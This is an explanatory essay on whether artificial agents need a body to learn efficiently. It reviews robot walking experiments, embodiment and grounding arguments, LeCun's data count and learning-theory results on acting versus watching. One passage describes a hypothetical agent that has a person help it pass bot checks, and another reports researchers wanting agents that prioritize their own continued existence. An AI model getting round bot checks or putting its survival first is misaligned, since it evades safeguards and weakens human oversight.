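# Whether artificial agents need a body to learn efficiently

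## What a body gives a learner, and what efficient learning means

In AI research, embodiment means having a body through which an agent senses and acts on its surroundings. The body may be a physical robot or a simulated one. Researchers disagree about how much a body matters for learning. Some think an agent must act in the world through its own body to learn quickly, or to learn certain things at all. Others see a body as one convenient source of data that recorded text, video or other experience can replace.

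Two experiments with the same model of robot, the four-legged Unitree A1, illustrate the dispute. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) had a physical A1 learn to walk by trying, with no prior training. At first it shuffled slowly backwards, but after fewer than 20,000 motor commands, about 17 minutes of experience, it walked. In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a language model whose training text presumably included a great deal about legs and gaits, write target positions for the twelve joints of a simulated A1. The robot walked, though somewhat worse than under an ordinary controller. It walked best when the researchers also gave GPT-4 five seconds of sensor readings and joint commands from a controller that could already walk, and its walking got worse as they shortened that record.

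GPT-4 is several generations old, and researchers have since put much stronger general-purpose models in control of robots, but the contrast is still a useful place to start because it is hard to say exactly what made the difference. The physical A1 chose its own movements, learned from its own falls, and could sense its limbs. GPT-4 had none of this during training. It was also slow, so the simulation had to pause while it produced each answer. "Having a body" combines several advantages, which may not all matter equally.

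### What counts as a body

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing considered giving a learning machine a body. Brooks (1991) summarises the report in *Intelligence Without Reason*. Turing imagined a machine with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, and thought that learning languages in particular would depend on sense organs and locomotion. He judged building such a machine impractical and recommended games and code-breaking instead, since they "require little contact with the outside world". According to Brooks, Turing set the body aside for technical reasons, and researchers in the field then forgot that he had.

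*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology roboticist Rodney Brooks, proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. Grounding is the connection between an agent's internal symbols and the things they stand for. Brooks thought that earlier programs lacked it, because their symbols had meaning only for the people watching. A robot with sensors could do without most of the symbols, since it could look again instead of consulting a stored description. His first robot, Allen, had one layer of control that kept it away from obstacles, a second that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects with a three-layer program that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. These machines are good evidence that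 competent behaviour may need very little internal machinery. They are weaker evidence about learning, since Brooks's group designed Allen's layers by hand.

Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued in 1999 that the movement of animals and robots depends on shape, mass distribution and friction as well as on commands from a central controller, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Embodied Intelligence*. In 2005, the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser turned to development. Their embodiment hypothesis, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, is that an agent becomes intelligent by interacting with its surroundings through combined sensing and movement.

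"Embodied AI" then became the name of a field, and the term widened. In 2022, Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* applied it to any agent that can probe and change its environment, including agents that amount to a movable camera in a simulated kitchen. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped start this work, told the magazine that "the meaning of embodiment is not the body itself" but the need to interact with one's surroundings. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, go further and include an intelligent router that senses traffic in a telecommunications network and adapts to it.

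If "body" is defined so broadly that a router has one, then so does nearly every program that learns from the results of its actions, and whether a body helps can no longer be separated from whether acting helps. It is better to distinguish three cases. A physical body is a machine in the world. A simulated body exists only inside a physics simulation but has its own shape, mass, joints and sensors. A program that recommends videos or runs commands on a computer has neither kind of body, even if it interacts with its surroundings constantly.

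### Four things a body supplies

One thing a body gives a learner is *interaction*, in which the agent chooses an action and observes the result. A passive learner instead learns from data it had no part in choosing or producing. Interaction lets a learner test a guess. If pushing a leg back seems to move the robot forward, the learner can push again, harder, and see what happens.

*Self-generated data*, which is closely related to the previous concept and easy to confuse with it, is data that results from the learner's own current behaviour, including its mistakes. A recording of an expert walker contains few of the stumbles that a beginner makes, so a beginner can learn little from it about how to recover from them. A robot that learns from its own attempts collects data about falling for as long as it keeps falling. How soon the learner uses new data may also matter. In simulations by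 Smith and colleagues, training was faster and steadier when the learner updated itself after every movement than when it waited until the end of each attempt.

The *bodily senses* are touch, force and proprioception, the sense of the position and motion of one's own limbs. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that encoders in a legged robot measure the angle of each joint, an inertial unit measures how the trunk turns and accelerates, and sensors in the feet register contact or force. Touch-sensitive skin covering the whole body remains rare because it wears out and is hard to build in. The A1 in the walking experiment learned from bodily senses alone, with no camera input.

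Smith and Gasser offer an example of what touch might add to sight. Nine-month-old babies often fail to get a toy out of a transparent box with an opening on one side, because they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. Babies who had transparent buckets among their toys for a month found the opening more quickly than babies given opaque buckets. Smith and Gasser conclude that the babies had learned through touch which visual cues mean "solid". That seems plausible, but the babies with transparent buckets also saw more transparent surfaces, so the result does not isolate the effect of touch.

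Finally, a body can provide *helpful mechanics*. An agent's morphology, meaning its limbs, joints, mass and springiness, can solve part of a problem before any learning begins, which leaves less to learn. The standard example is the passive walker, a pair of legs that swings like two coupled pendulums and alternates its steps without a controller. Smith and colleagues mention an earlier learning robot of this type that walked even with its control switched off.

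Software can interact and generate its own data fully without a body. Paolo and colleagues point to the systems that choose content on social media, which learn almost entirely from how users respond to their choices and sometimes show an item to find out whether a user likes it. Such a program has no limbs to sense or swing. It could receive recordings of another body's joint angles or forces, but they would not be consequences of its own movements. A simulated body can supply all four things a body gives a learner, within the limits of the simulator's physics. So when a robot outperforms a model trained on text, the cause may be something that doesn't require a body, such as interaction or self-generated data.

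### How machines learn to act

A few terms recur throughout the research. A *policy* is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. In *reinforcement learning* the agent finds a policy by trial and error. After each action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ it receives a number, the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

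$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the A1 the reward was highest when the robot moved forward at about the intended speed, with a small deduction for turning.

In *imitation learning*, an agent copies the recorded behaviour of a person or another agent instead of searching for its own. The recorded behaviour rarely fits the learner's body exactly. Frey and colleagues describe how engineers who want a robot to move like a person or a dog must first adapt the motion to the robot's different limb lengths and mass distribution, and then usually train the robot to follow it by reinforcement learning.

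A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what happens next, often given a proposed action. Once it is accurate enough, the agent can practise inside the model and make fewer real attempts. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) used one to teach a physical A1 robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in an hour. A standard reinforcement learning method without a world model, given the same small amount of experience, learned only to roll over.

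*Pretraining* is a first, broad stage of training on large amounts of recorded data, before any particular task. A pretrained language model can often learn a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*, and it is how GPT-4 used those five seconds of walking data.

### Three currencies of efficiency

"Efficient" has more than one meaning in this literature, which causes much of the apparent disagreement. Smith and colleagues want to keep the number of samples, the amount of computation and the elapsed time low. A sample is one step of experience, made up of an observation, an action and its result. A learner is more *sample efficient* if it needs less experience to reach a given level of performance.

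A robot can learn in a short time and still need a lot of experience. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) also trained a four-legged robot in under 20 minutes, using 4,096 simulated copies of it. Training took 1,500 rounds of 98,304 samples each, or about 147 million samples in total. (Smith and colleagues list a tenth of that in their comparison of methods, but the settings in the original paper give the larger number.) At fifty samples per second of robot time, one robot would have needed about 34 days to collect them.

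| Training run | Learner | Samples | Experience in robot time | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | one physical A1 | under 20,000 | about 17 minutes | about 20 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | one physical A1, starting on its back | about 72,000 | about 1 hour | about 1 hour |
| Rudin and colleagues | 4,096 simulated ANYmal robots | about 147 million | about 34 days | under 20 minutes |

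The two fastest runs both took about 20 minutes, but the simulated one used more than 7,000 times as many samples as the physical one. The tasks were not equally hard, since the simulated robots also learned to handle stairs and obstacles, while the physical A1 learned only to walk forward on one surface at a time. Even so, the difference in difficulty does not make the two results equivalent.

A learner can use more computation to reduce the number of samples it needs, or use more samples to reduce the computation spent on each. In the A1 experiment, a laptop updated the network that estimates future reward twenty times for every movement of the robot, instead of the usual once. This extracted more from each sample but required more computation. Training in simulation does the reverse, because experience is so easy to generate that there is little reason to save it. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues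 (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, cut the time needed to train a humanoid to walk to a quarter of an hour on one graphics processor, with thousands of simulated copies running at once. Frey and colleagues report that training entirely in simulation is now widespread for legged robots and typically condenses thousands of hours of simulated experience into one policy. Where no good simulator exists, this option is unavailable, and the number of samples matters most.

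### Total and marginal cost

Comparisons of learning efficiency also depend on how much of a learner's experience is counted, and this affects comparisons with language models most. *Marginal experience* is the extra experience needed to learn one new task. *Total experience* is everything the learner has ever learned from. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes how a model usually trains on books, news and other material from the web, and then needs few or no examples of a new task.

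In the GPT-4 experiment, walking took only fifty additional time steps of data, far fewer than the 20,000 samples the physical A1 needed. The total also included GPT-4's enormous body of training text and the experience of the controller that supplied the fifty steps. Wang and colleagues had first trained that controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A more recent system also relies on walking experience that is easy to overlook. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a language model turns a spoken command into three numbers for speed and turning. It needs no experience of walking because a separate policy, learned by reinforcement learning, does all the balancing and stepping.

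Robots that learn "from scratch" also depend on preparation that is easy to overlook, though less of it. The A1 used a policy from earlier work to stand up after a fall. Its designers had also tuned the training method in simulation and limited how far each joint could move; without such limits, the simulated robot made no progress. Animals further complicate measures of learning efficiency, because a newborn already has whatever evolution has built in. Paolo and colleagues compare pretrained models to this inheritance.

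An engineer who already has a pretrained model cares about the marginal figure. Determining whether a bodiless learner is slower than an embodied one requires comparing the totals, or at least holding prior training equal.

### Three claims about the body

People who say that intelligence "needs" a body may be making any of three claims, and evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on another.

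*Strict necessity* is the claim that some things cannot be learned without a body. The physical grounding hypothesis is one example. Another is the claim by Paolo and colleagues that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can achieve true understanding, although a router would count as such an agent under their broad definition. A single bodiless learner with the ability in question is enough to refute a claim of this kind, but only if the claim's defenders have said beforehand what would count as having the ability, which is hard to do for "true understanding".

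*Necessity for efficiency* is the weaker claim that some things can be learned without a body, but only with far more data or time. A single success without a body cannot refute this claim. Refuting it requires comparing learners that differ in little besides whether they have a body. The comparison must specify which resource it measures, such as data or time, and include what each learner used in earlier training.

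The weakest claim is that a body is a *practical aid*, one of several useful ways to save data or time. Smith and colleagues make this kind of claim when they argue for training robots on real ground. A simulator's designers cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet, and a robot that learns where it works does not depend on their foresight.

A physical body is not necessary for learning to walk. Rudin and colleagues trained walking policies using only experience from a simulated body with legs, joints and weight. When they loaded one of these policies into a physical ANYmal, the robot climbed stairs.

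## The arguments that a body is necessary, and the replies

People who argue that a body is necessary are usually talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can learn and do as wide a range of things as a person can. Four arguments dominate the debate, and if sound, they would support different claims.

### Every agreed example has a body

The most direct argument appeals to known cases. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, report on a workshop where neuroscientists and engineers discussed what AI could take from the study of brains. They argue that the only agents everyone agrees to call intelligent have bodies. They add that octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees show complex behaviour continuous with that of humans, so intelligence is older and more widespread than language. They hypothesise that general intelligence requires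 a body, though a body may not be enough. Bing Brunton, a biologist who took part, makes much the same argument in a personal statement, and Paolo and colleagues cite the same pattern in support of building embodied systems.

If the argument from known examples worked, it would establish that a body is strictly necessary. But the examples are too alike. They all also consist of living cells and have a metabolism, so the same reasoning would make those requirements too. Octopus intelligence probably evolved separately from that of vertebrates, which adds a little variety. But natural selection works only on organisms, so it never produced a candidate without a body that could have succeeded or failed.

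Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, make a similar reply. They suggest that bodies may have contributed a hard, long-running goal, survival, in a world that is full of information and keeps changing. An equally demanding digital environment might have the same effect. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls human intelligence "a sample of one" and tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans happen to have. Counting a body among those requirements would take an independent reason to think it matters, which a list of examples can't provide.

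There is also less agreement now about which systems have general intelligence. In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that general intelligence without a body already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". According to Johnson's summary, they set out three levels of evidence and hold that the best language models meet the first two, ordinary conversation and expert problem solving. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence.

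While that dispute lasts, language models are not agreed examples of general intelligence. But part of the disagreement may be about their lack of a body. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, point out that AGI has no accepted test, so calling a system generally intelligent is a subjective judgement. They argue that a system with only language would not convince people. They may be right about how people judge. If so, every agreed example will still have a body, whatever bodiless systems learn to do, and the agreement will not be evidence about whether learning requires a body.

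### Symbols need grounding

The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, offers an independent reason. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one string of characters to the next without finding out what any of them meant. A program that only relates symbols to other symbols seems to be in the same position. The argument from there to a body runs:

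1. An agent understands a symbol only if something connects the symbol to the thing it stands for.
2. Only acting in the world through a body can make that connection.
3. Therefore an agent without a body does not understand the symbols it uses.

This too is an argument for strict necessity. The first premise is Harnad's, but the second is not clearly his, since he proposed tying basic symbols to categories learned through the senses, which requires sensors but not obviously limbs. Others supply the second premise. In a statement published by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscientist Joe Paton asks how a language model could ever grasp the meaning of "grasp" without having grasped anything. In the same collection, the computer scientist Yiannis Aloimonos notes that the motor and visual areas of the brain become active when people understand language. He proposes giving a machine's verbs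 their meaning through a "praxicon", a store of movements and how they feel. The brain activity shows that bodily representations accompany understanding in people who have bodies, but not whether anything else could serve the same function.

Paolo and colleagues give a different reason for the second premise. They argue that a language model trained on a fixed set of texts learns which words go together but misses what causes what. Yet they expect that future language models could learn continually from their users, and they would count such assistants as "embodied agents within a symbolic realm". As with their router, the argument therefore supports a need for interaction rather than for a body.

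Ma and Narayanan accept that symbols need grounding but deny that this requires a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings by reference to something outside the symbols. For a program that controls a computer, the word "file" can meet this condition. If the program deletes a file and then tries to open it, it gets an error, even if text describing a different outcome would have seemed plausible. Some philosophers go further and argue that text alone can ground meaning, citing findings such as Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's 2024 report that language models represent places and dates internally in an orderly way. Ma and Narayanan leave that question open because their argument does not depend on it.

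Their case depends on defining an intelligent agent as one that has four properties, which they drew from five established definitions of intelligence. They argue that an agent can have each of these properties without a body.

The first is *motivation*, the ability to rank situations as better or worse and work towards the better ones. Language models acquire a ranking without a body, when people rate their answers during training. Some theorists want more than a ranking. The neurologist Antonio Damasio ties reason to the regulation of a living body, and Paolo and colleagues want agents that prioritize their own continued existence, so that they have a stake in getting things right. Even this stronger motivation doesn't obviously require a body, since Paolo and colleagues themselves describe social media recommendation systems, which have no bodies, as having goals tied to their survival.

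*Prediction* is the easiest of the four. Language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Ma and Narayanan conclude that prediction needs neither a body nor grounding.

They argue that *understanding of causes* requires interaction, because an agent has to see what changes when it acts. They cite language models that perform better when given software tools and shown the results. A program that alters one line of code, runs it and compares the output has carried out a small experiment. But this teaches it about causes in software, and the argument doesn't establish that such learning carries over to friction or balance. Learning theory addresses the more general question of how much acting adds to watching.

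The last property is *learning from experience*. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves, which is enough to show that a bodiless program can learn from its own experience. Ma and Narayanan overstate the evidence slightly by also listing the prediction of protein structures as a success of trial and error. The program that did this, AlphaFold, learned mainly from structures that scientists had already worked out.

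They do not show that it learns efficiently. *An Eye for an ’I’* (Miller, 2025), a master's thesis that defends embodiment, compares the Go program AlphaGo with Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016. AlphaGo trained on more than 160,000 recorded games and then played millions against versions of itself, while Lee could have played no more than about 50,000 in his life. Miller sees gaps like this as a reason to give machines richer senses and more control over what they sense. But Go makes almost no use of the body. Lee may have needed fewer games because he drew on experience from outside Go, or because he had a better way of learning from each game, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

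So a program can have each of the four properties without a body, at least in the forms that Ma and Narayanan define. This refutes the claim that intelligence in their sense strictly requires a body. Someone who counts skill with physical objects as part of intelligence will reject their definition, and Ma and Narayanan admit that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They think a system could acquire physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects behave, from images and other recordings, given enough data and computation. But they call this "extremely inefficient compared to embodiment" and allow that bodily experience may be the only workable route. They therefore accept that a body is necessary for learning about the physical world efficiently, though they offer no measurements of the difference in efficiency.

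The two sides are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it has a shape, physical constraints and continuous feedback from its surroundings. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world and call other environments digital. A simulated robot could therefore satisfy the workshop's hypothesis that a body is necessary, yet count as an agent without a body under Ma and Narayanan's definition. The two sides' substantive disagreement is about agents such as the one Ma and Narayanan imagine, which runs on a server, browses the internet and earns money by selling code, with a person helping it pass bot checks.

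### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers were good at things people find difficult, such as chess, and poor at things people do without thinking, such as picking up an object. This pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, has persisted even as much of the technology has changed. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with housework that a ten-year-old can do without training.

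The skills that are hardest to give a machine are ones that people and animals exercise with their bodies. To conclude from this pattern that machines need bodies to catch up, one must also assume that the best explanation is that learners need a body to acquire such skills, or to acquire them efficiently. Since the paradox concerns difficulty, the more natural conclusion is that a body is needed to learn efficiently, and only for this class of skills.

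The robots that struggle with housework already have bodies. They have cameras and motors, they can act and observe the results, and many can sense force, so the lack of a body cannot explain why they struggle. A serious possibility is that their bodies are not good enough because they lack sensitive skin and compliant hands. That is a claim about particular senses and mechanics, which experiments can test one at a time.

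Moravec's own explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning for a very short time, so people inherit most of the machinery for seeing and moving but have to struggle with reasoning. In a statement for the workshop, the engineer Ali Minai similarly argues that animals start learning with specialised brain structures that evolution produced, whereas most AI systems start with a uniform network and few built-in assumptions, and have to make up the difference with data and computation. Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist, doubts that correlations between words could ever reproduce what he calls "the frozen wisdom of evolution", and suggests robotics as a more promising route.

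If this explanation is right, the paradox is mainly evidence about inherited structure. A defender of the body can answer that this structure evolved over countless generations of animals with bodies. That is true, but a newborn foal inherits the structure without repeating that history. In a machine, design or pretraining might replace inheritance, much as Rudin and colleagues could copy a finished walking policy into a robot that had never taken a step.

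Not all of the old skills have stayed hard for machines, either. In their account of the paradox, Ma and Narayanan mention socialising and recognising emotions alongside grasping. Jean-Marc Fellous writes in his workshop statement that AI has made significant progress in recognising human emotions and in displaying convincing ones. Bakshi cites studies in which GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on most tests of working out what others believe or intend, although other researchers found that rewording the questions made language models do much worse. These abilities are ancient, or at least rest on ancient ones, and machines acquired much of them from recordings of people. This may be because people have written down and filmed much of social life, whereas hardly anyone has recorded the forces in a hand as it washes dishes. If the shortage of data explains the gap, robots are one way to collect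 the missing data, and how far text and video can substitute for it is an empirical question.

### LeCun's data count

LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that develops world models, has an argument that rests on arithmetic. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) set out a recent version in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report on an interview clip. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain:

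$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s/hour} \times 2 \times 10^6 \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three bytes each, that makes

$$(2 \text{ to } 3) \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens} \times 3 \text{ bytes/token} = (6 \text{ to } 9) \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

LeCun rounds both totals to about $10^{14}$ bytes, or 100 terabytes. He argues that a small child has therefore already taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest models are trained on as text, and that text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, and that machines must learn to understand the physical world.

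The multiplication is right, given the inputs, but the result fits badly with another common complaint about language models. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at the same workshop, contrasts children, who learn words and concepts from a handful of examples, with models that need essentially the whole internet. A child seems to use less data than a model if one counts only words, but LeCun's calculation counts every byte that reaches the eyes, and by that measure the child used slightly more.

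Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this count, an hour lying in a cot looking at the ceiling delivers 7.2 gigabytes, or 2.4 billion tokens, though most of that hour repeats the first few seconds. The figure is less inflated than it would be for the same number of bytes of raw camera footage, because the retina compresses the image and picks out features before passing the signal on, as Cornelia Fermüller notes in another of the workshop statements. Still, nobody knows how much of the 100 terabytes teaches a child anything, or how much of the model's text, which also contains plenty of repetition, teaches the model anything.

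Children born blind are a stronger objection to the count of visual data. They receive almost none of this data, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around, so human intelligence cannot require sight on this scale. Blind children do have touch, hearing and movement, however, so their case does not settle how important a body is.

Even if one accepts the count, it does not depend on having a body. A camera can record 16,000 hours of video at two megabytes a second, and a model can train on the result without moving. LeCun's wording fits this reading. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him arguing in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. If sound, the argument would show that human-level intelligence strictly requires something besides text. To support any of the three claims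 about a body, it would also need the premise that only an embodied learner can get the missing data, and recorded video is a counterexample. A child does choose where to look, which a model trained on recordings cannot do, but choosing adds no bytes to the total, so any advantage it brings needs a separate argument.

LeCun's case must rest on more than the amount of sensory data. In Seoul he said that today's language models capture knowledge effectively from text, images and video, but still lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. He proposes a world model, whose predictions a system can use to plan. Training one may require records of actions and their results, but the learner need not have performed the actions itself.

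His other example from Seoul was driving. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that no one has built a "level 5" self-driving car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He takes this as a sign that the physical world is much harder for machines than language is.

A teenager's few hours of driving lessons add to years of other experience. Someone who is awake for fourteen hours a day between the ages of four and seventeen adds about 66,000 waking hours to the 16,000 from before age four, and spends many of them judging distances, dodging other people, riding in cars and learning what drivers do at junctions. Twenty hours of lessons would be about one four-thousandth of the total. Perhaps the lessons can be so short because of all that earlier practice with a body, which would support the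 claim that a body is necessary for efficient learning. But comparing the teenager with a self-driving car can't show this, because the car has a body too. It has sensors, steering and brakes, and it acts on the road and is affected by the results. The teenager and the car differ in their inherited structure, earlier experience and method of learning, and having a body is one of the few things they share.

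## What learning theory says acting adds to watching

Learning theory studies learners much simpler than a teenager or a self-driving car, so a mathematician can change one thing about them and prove what follows. Four results from this field bear on whether an agent learns more by acting than by watching. In each, acting has an advantage, sometimes an enormous one, but only under conditions that are easy to forget.

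### Choosing which question to ask

Suppose a learner has to predict whether a push will move a heavy box. The box always stays put below some threshold force and always slides above it. Forces run from 0 to 1, and each push yields one label, "moved" or "stayed". The learner must estimate the threshold closely enough to mispredict at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pushes.

A passive learner sees the results of pushes of random force. Only those close to the threshold help to narrow it down, and on average just one push in every $1/\varepsilon$ lands in the stretch of width $\varepsilon$ above it. The learner therefore needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, compares this with a learner that picks its own questions by binary search. It tries the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the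 threshold, and repeats. After $k$ pushes an interval of width $2^{-k}$ remains, so the learner can stop once

$$k \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the passive learner needs about 1,000 pushes and the active learner needs 10, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. For an error of one in a million, the passive learner needs about a million and the active learner about 20. *Activized Learning* (2011) states more exactly that $\log_2(m) + 1$ chosen labels can replace $m$ random ones.

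In Dasgupta's version, the active learner still draws about $1/\varepsilon$ examples but needs labels for fewer of them. This helps a company that has a million photographs but can pay annotators to label only some of them. A learner that can set the force itself doesn't need the pool of examples, so it needs less experience as well as fewer labels.

The advantage disappears for some questions that look hardly any harder. Suppose a learner turns a radio dial to find a station that occupies a thousandth of the band. Silence at one setting rules out little besides that setting. Dasgupta proves that any method of choosing settings may therefore need on the order of 1,000 tries. If the station occupies a fifth of the band, about five random tries will find it, and two binary searches of about ten tries each will then locate its edges. The number of tries an active learner needs in this problem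 thus ranges from about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to about $1/\varepsilon$, depending on the station's width.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) considers a learner that can also ask for an example its current guess gets wrong. When tuning a radio, knowing one setting where the station is audible brings the number of settings the learner must try back down to about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A recording of somebody else tuning the radio could supply that setting, so a learner may do best by watching first and then acting.

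Errors in the labels do more damage, because one wrong answer can make binary search discard the half that contains the threshold. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) discusses a lower bound due to Matti Kääriäinen for cases where even the best rule errs a fraction $\eta$ of the time. To get within $\varepsilon$ of that rule, an active learner may need on the order of $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 10,000. A passive learner may need about $\eta/\varepsilon^2$, or 100,000, so choosing queries saves a factor of ten, whereas earlier it cut 1,000 to 10 and a million to 20. These are worst cases, and the survey *Active Learning* (2020) reports that choosing queries clearly helps in some noisy problems. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) recovers the exponential saving without assuming low noise by letting the learner decline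 to predict, for a penalty, where it is unsure. For the box, that would mean giving no prediction for forces very near the threshold.

### Finding out what causes what

A passive learner eventually solves the box problem, but there are other questions it can never answer just by watching.

Take a pump and a warning light in a control room. Each is on half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Perhaps the pump controls the light through an unreliable wire, or perhaps the light's circuit controls the pump. Both accounts predict the same records: both on 45% of the time, both off 45%, and 5% for each kind of mismatch. For any two variables $A$ and $B$,

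$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A, B) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B),$$

so a model in which $A$ comes first and a model in which $B$ comes first can fit the data equally well. More records only make both fits more precise, unless the learner can assume something further about how the variables influence each other.

An operator can distinguish between the two explanations by intervening. Before each trial, the operator tosses a coin and sets the light accordingly. If the light controls the pump, the two should still agree in about 18 of 20 trials. If the pump normally controls the light, they should agree in about 10, because the coin now determines the light instead.

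Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many experiments a learner needs to identify the causal relations among $N$ variables. They count each choice of which variables to randomise as one experiment, however many trials it takes to get exact statistics. If the learner can randomise any number of variables at once, $\log_2(N) + 1$ experiments are enough, and when $N$ is a power of two, the worst case requires that many. If it can randomise only one variable at a time, it needs $N - 1$ experiments when $N$ is greater than two.

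The learner can choose its experiments so that, for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. With eight variables, it can number them in binary from 000 to 111. In the first experiment it randomises those whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and in the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so three experiments test every pair. But the learner randomises variable 111 every time, so it never sees whether anything influences that variable. A fourth round, in which it only watches, fills this gap. Randomising one variable at a time would take seven experiments instead of four. With 1,024 variables, it would take 1,023 instead of 11.

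Few agents can vary 512 things at once. Eberhardt and colleagues also cover the case where a learner can randomise at most $k$ variables together, for $k$ below half of $N$, and their formula gives

$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k.$$

A robot that could change two variables at a time, one with each hand, would need 767 experiments for 1,024 variables. A program that can change hundreds of software settings at once would need far fewer.

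Watching alone sometimes reveals a causal direction. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn. If rain and sprinkler use are unrelated overall but related on days when the lawn is wet, the wet lawn must be the effect. The worst case for watching is a system in which every variable is directly connected to every other, because no such pattern appears there.

The proofs also assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases get recorded. If a hidden timer had switched both the pump and the light, randomising the light would have produced 10 agreements in 20, the same as if the pump controlled the light. To tell the two cases apart, the operator would have had to randomise the pump too.

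This comes closer than the box problem to showing that something is strictly necessary, but the requirement is only that somebody intervenes, not that the learner does. A stranger can learn as much as the operator from a table that records which values the operator set by coin toss. A great deal of text reports the results of experiments, so Paolo and colleagues' argument that a model trained on fixed text misses what causes what is too strong as a general claim. Such a model still cannot run an experiment that nobody has reported.

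### Mistakes that compound

Imitation learning has a problem of its own. A policy's actions affect what it sees next, so a small mistake can carry it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get, drawing on earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose that a copy $\pi$ of an expert $\pi^*$ picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, that the task lasts $T$ steps, and that each step costs at most 1. Then the expected total costs $J$ satisfy

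$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the copy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because it may then do everything wrong for up to $T$ steps.

Suppose a robot learns to walk down a corridor by copying an expert, and has a probability $\varepsilon = 0.001$ of erring at each step. The expert never touches a wall, so the demonstrations never show how to back away from one. When the robot errs, it ends up against the wall and stays there. On average it loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step walk and about 19 of a 200-step walk, nearly four times as many.

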